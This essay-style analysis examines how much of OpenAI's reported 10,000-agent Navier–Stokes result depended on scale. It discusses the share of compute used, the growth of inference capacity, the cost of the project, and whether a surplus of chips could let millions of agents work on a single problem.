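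The dispute over credit affects how much of the result should be attributed to scale. Buckmaster's September statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before it was public, and points out that its proofs are quite different. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If the data did help, part of the apparent effect of using 10,000 agents would be due to Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas.

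The result is famous, but mathematicians were not learning much from the AI's solution two weeks after it was announced, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026).

### Hardware, money or other uses

If the Navier–Stokes project used 1.6 percent of OpenAI's computing power, using all of it would have allowed about 60 times as many agents. But Jason Li of Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, a 60-fold increase equals 2.7 years of growth, so even a project using all of OpenAI's chips would fall well short of a ten-year discontinuity in the number of agents.

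Agent capacity has grown faster than computing power because a model's speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored text of the session from its memory, which can take longer than the calculation. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore describes an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. If OpenAI's capacity grows as fast as the world's, the share that ran 10,000 agents in September 2026 could run 46,000 a year later, as long as the model needs no more computing resources to run.

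Money was not much of an obstacle either. The project cost several times the $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim, but a few million dollars is little for a company its size. The main thing its researchers had to give up was work on other problems. Agents wrote 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens on other questions, and OpenAI moved agents away from some of those questions when Navier–Stokes looked more promising. If OpenAI had sold the computing to customers instead, it could have earned roughly the $15 million in Willison's calculation, plus whatever it charged for input tokens.

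A project 100 times larger, with a million agents, would cost $500 million at the same cost per agent. It would need 1.1 million Blackwell chips for four days, which is more computing than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. The company could afford the cost more easily than it could find the chips at short notice. It would have to turn away most of its customers and stop most of its research, or wait until it had built more data centers.

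A company that turned its existing computers to one task would have to turn away users who want more computing every month. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing 3.4-fold. Inside OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. That can't go on for long, but while it does, any large project has to compete with the company's own staff for computing.

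This would change if companies built more than their customers wanted. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. They base this on projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, since memory limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

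Li and Bye doubt that demand will keep up. If only a fifth of that computing went to paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would probably fall, and some of the gap would close as people found new uses for cheap agents. But if many chips still stood idle, their owners could put millions of agents on one problem without turning away customers. This would be the overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010, except that it would result from building too many computers for AI rather than from software arriving late.
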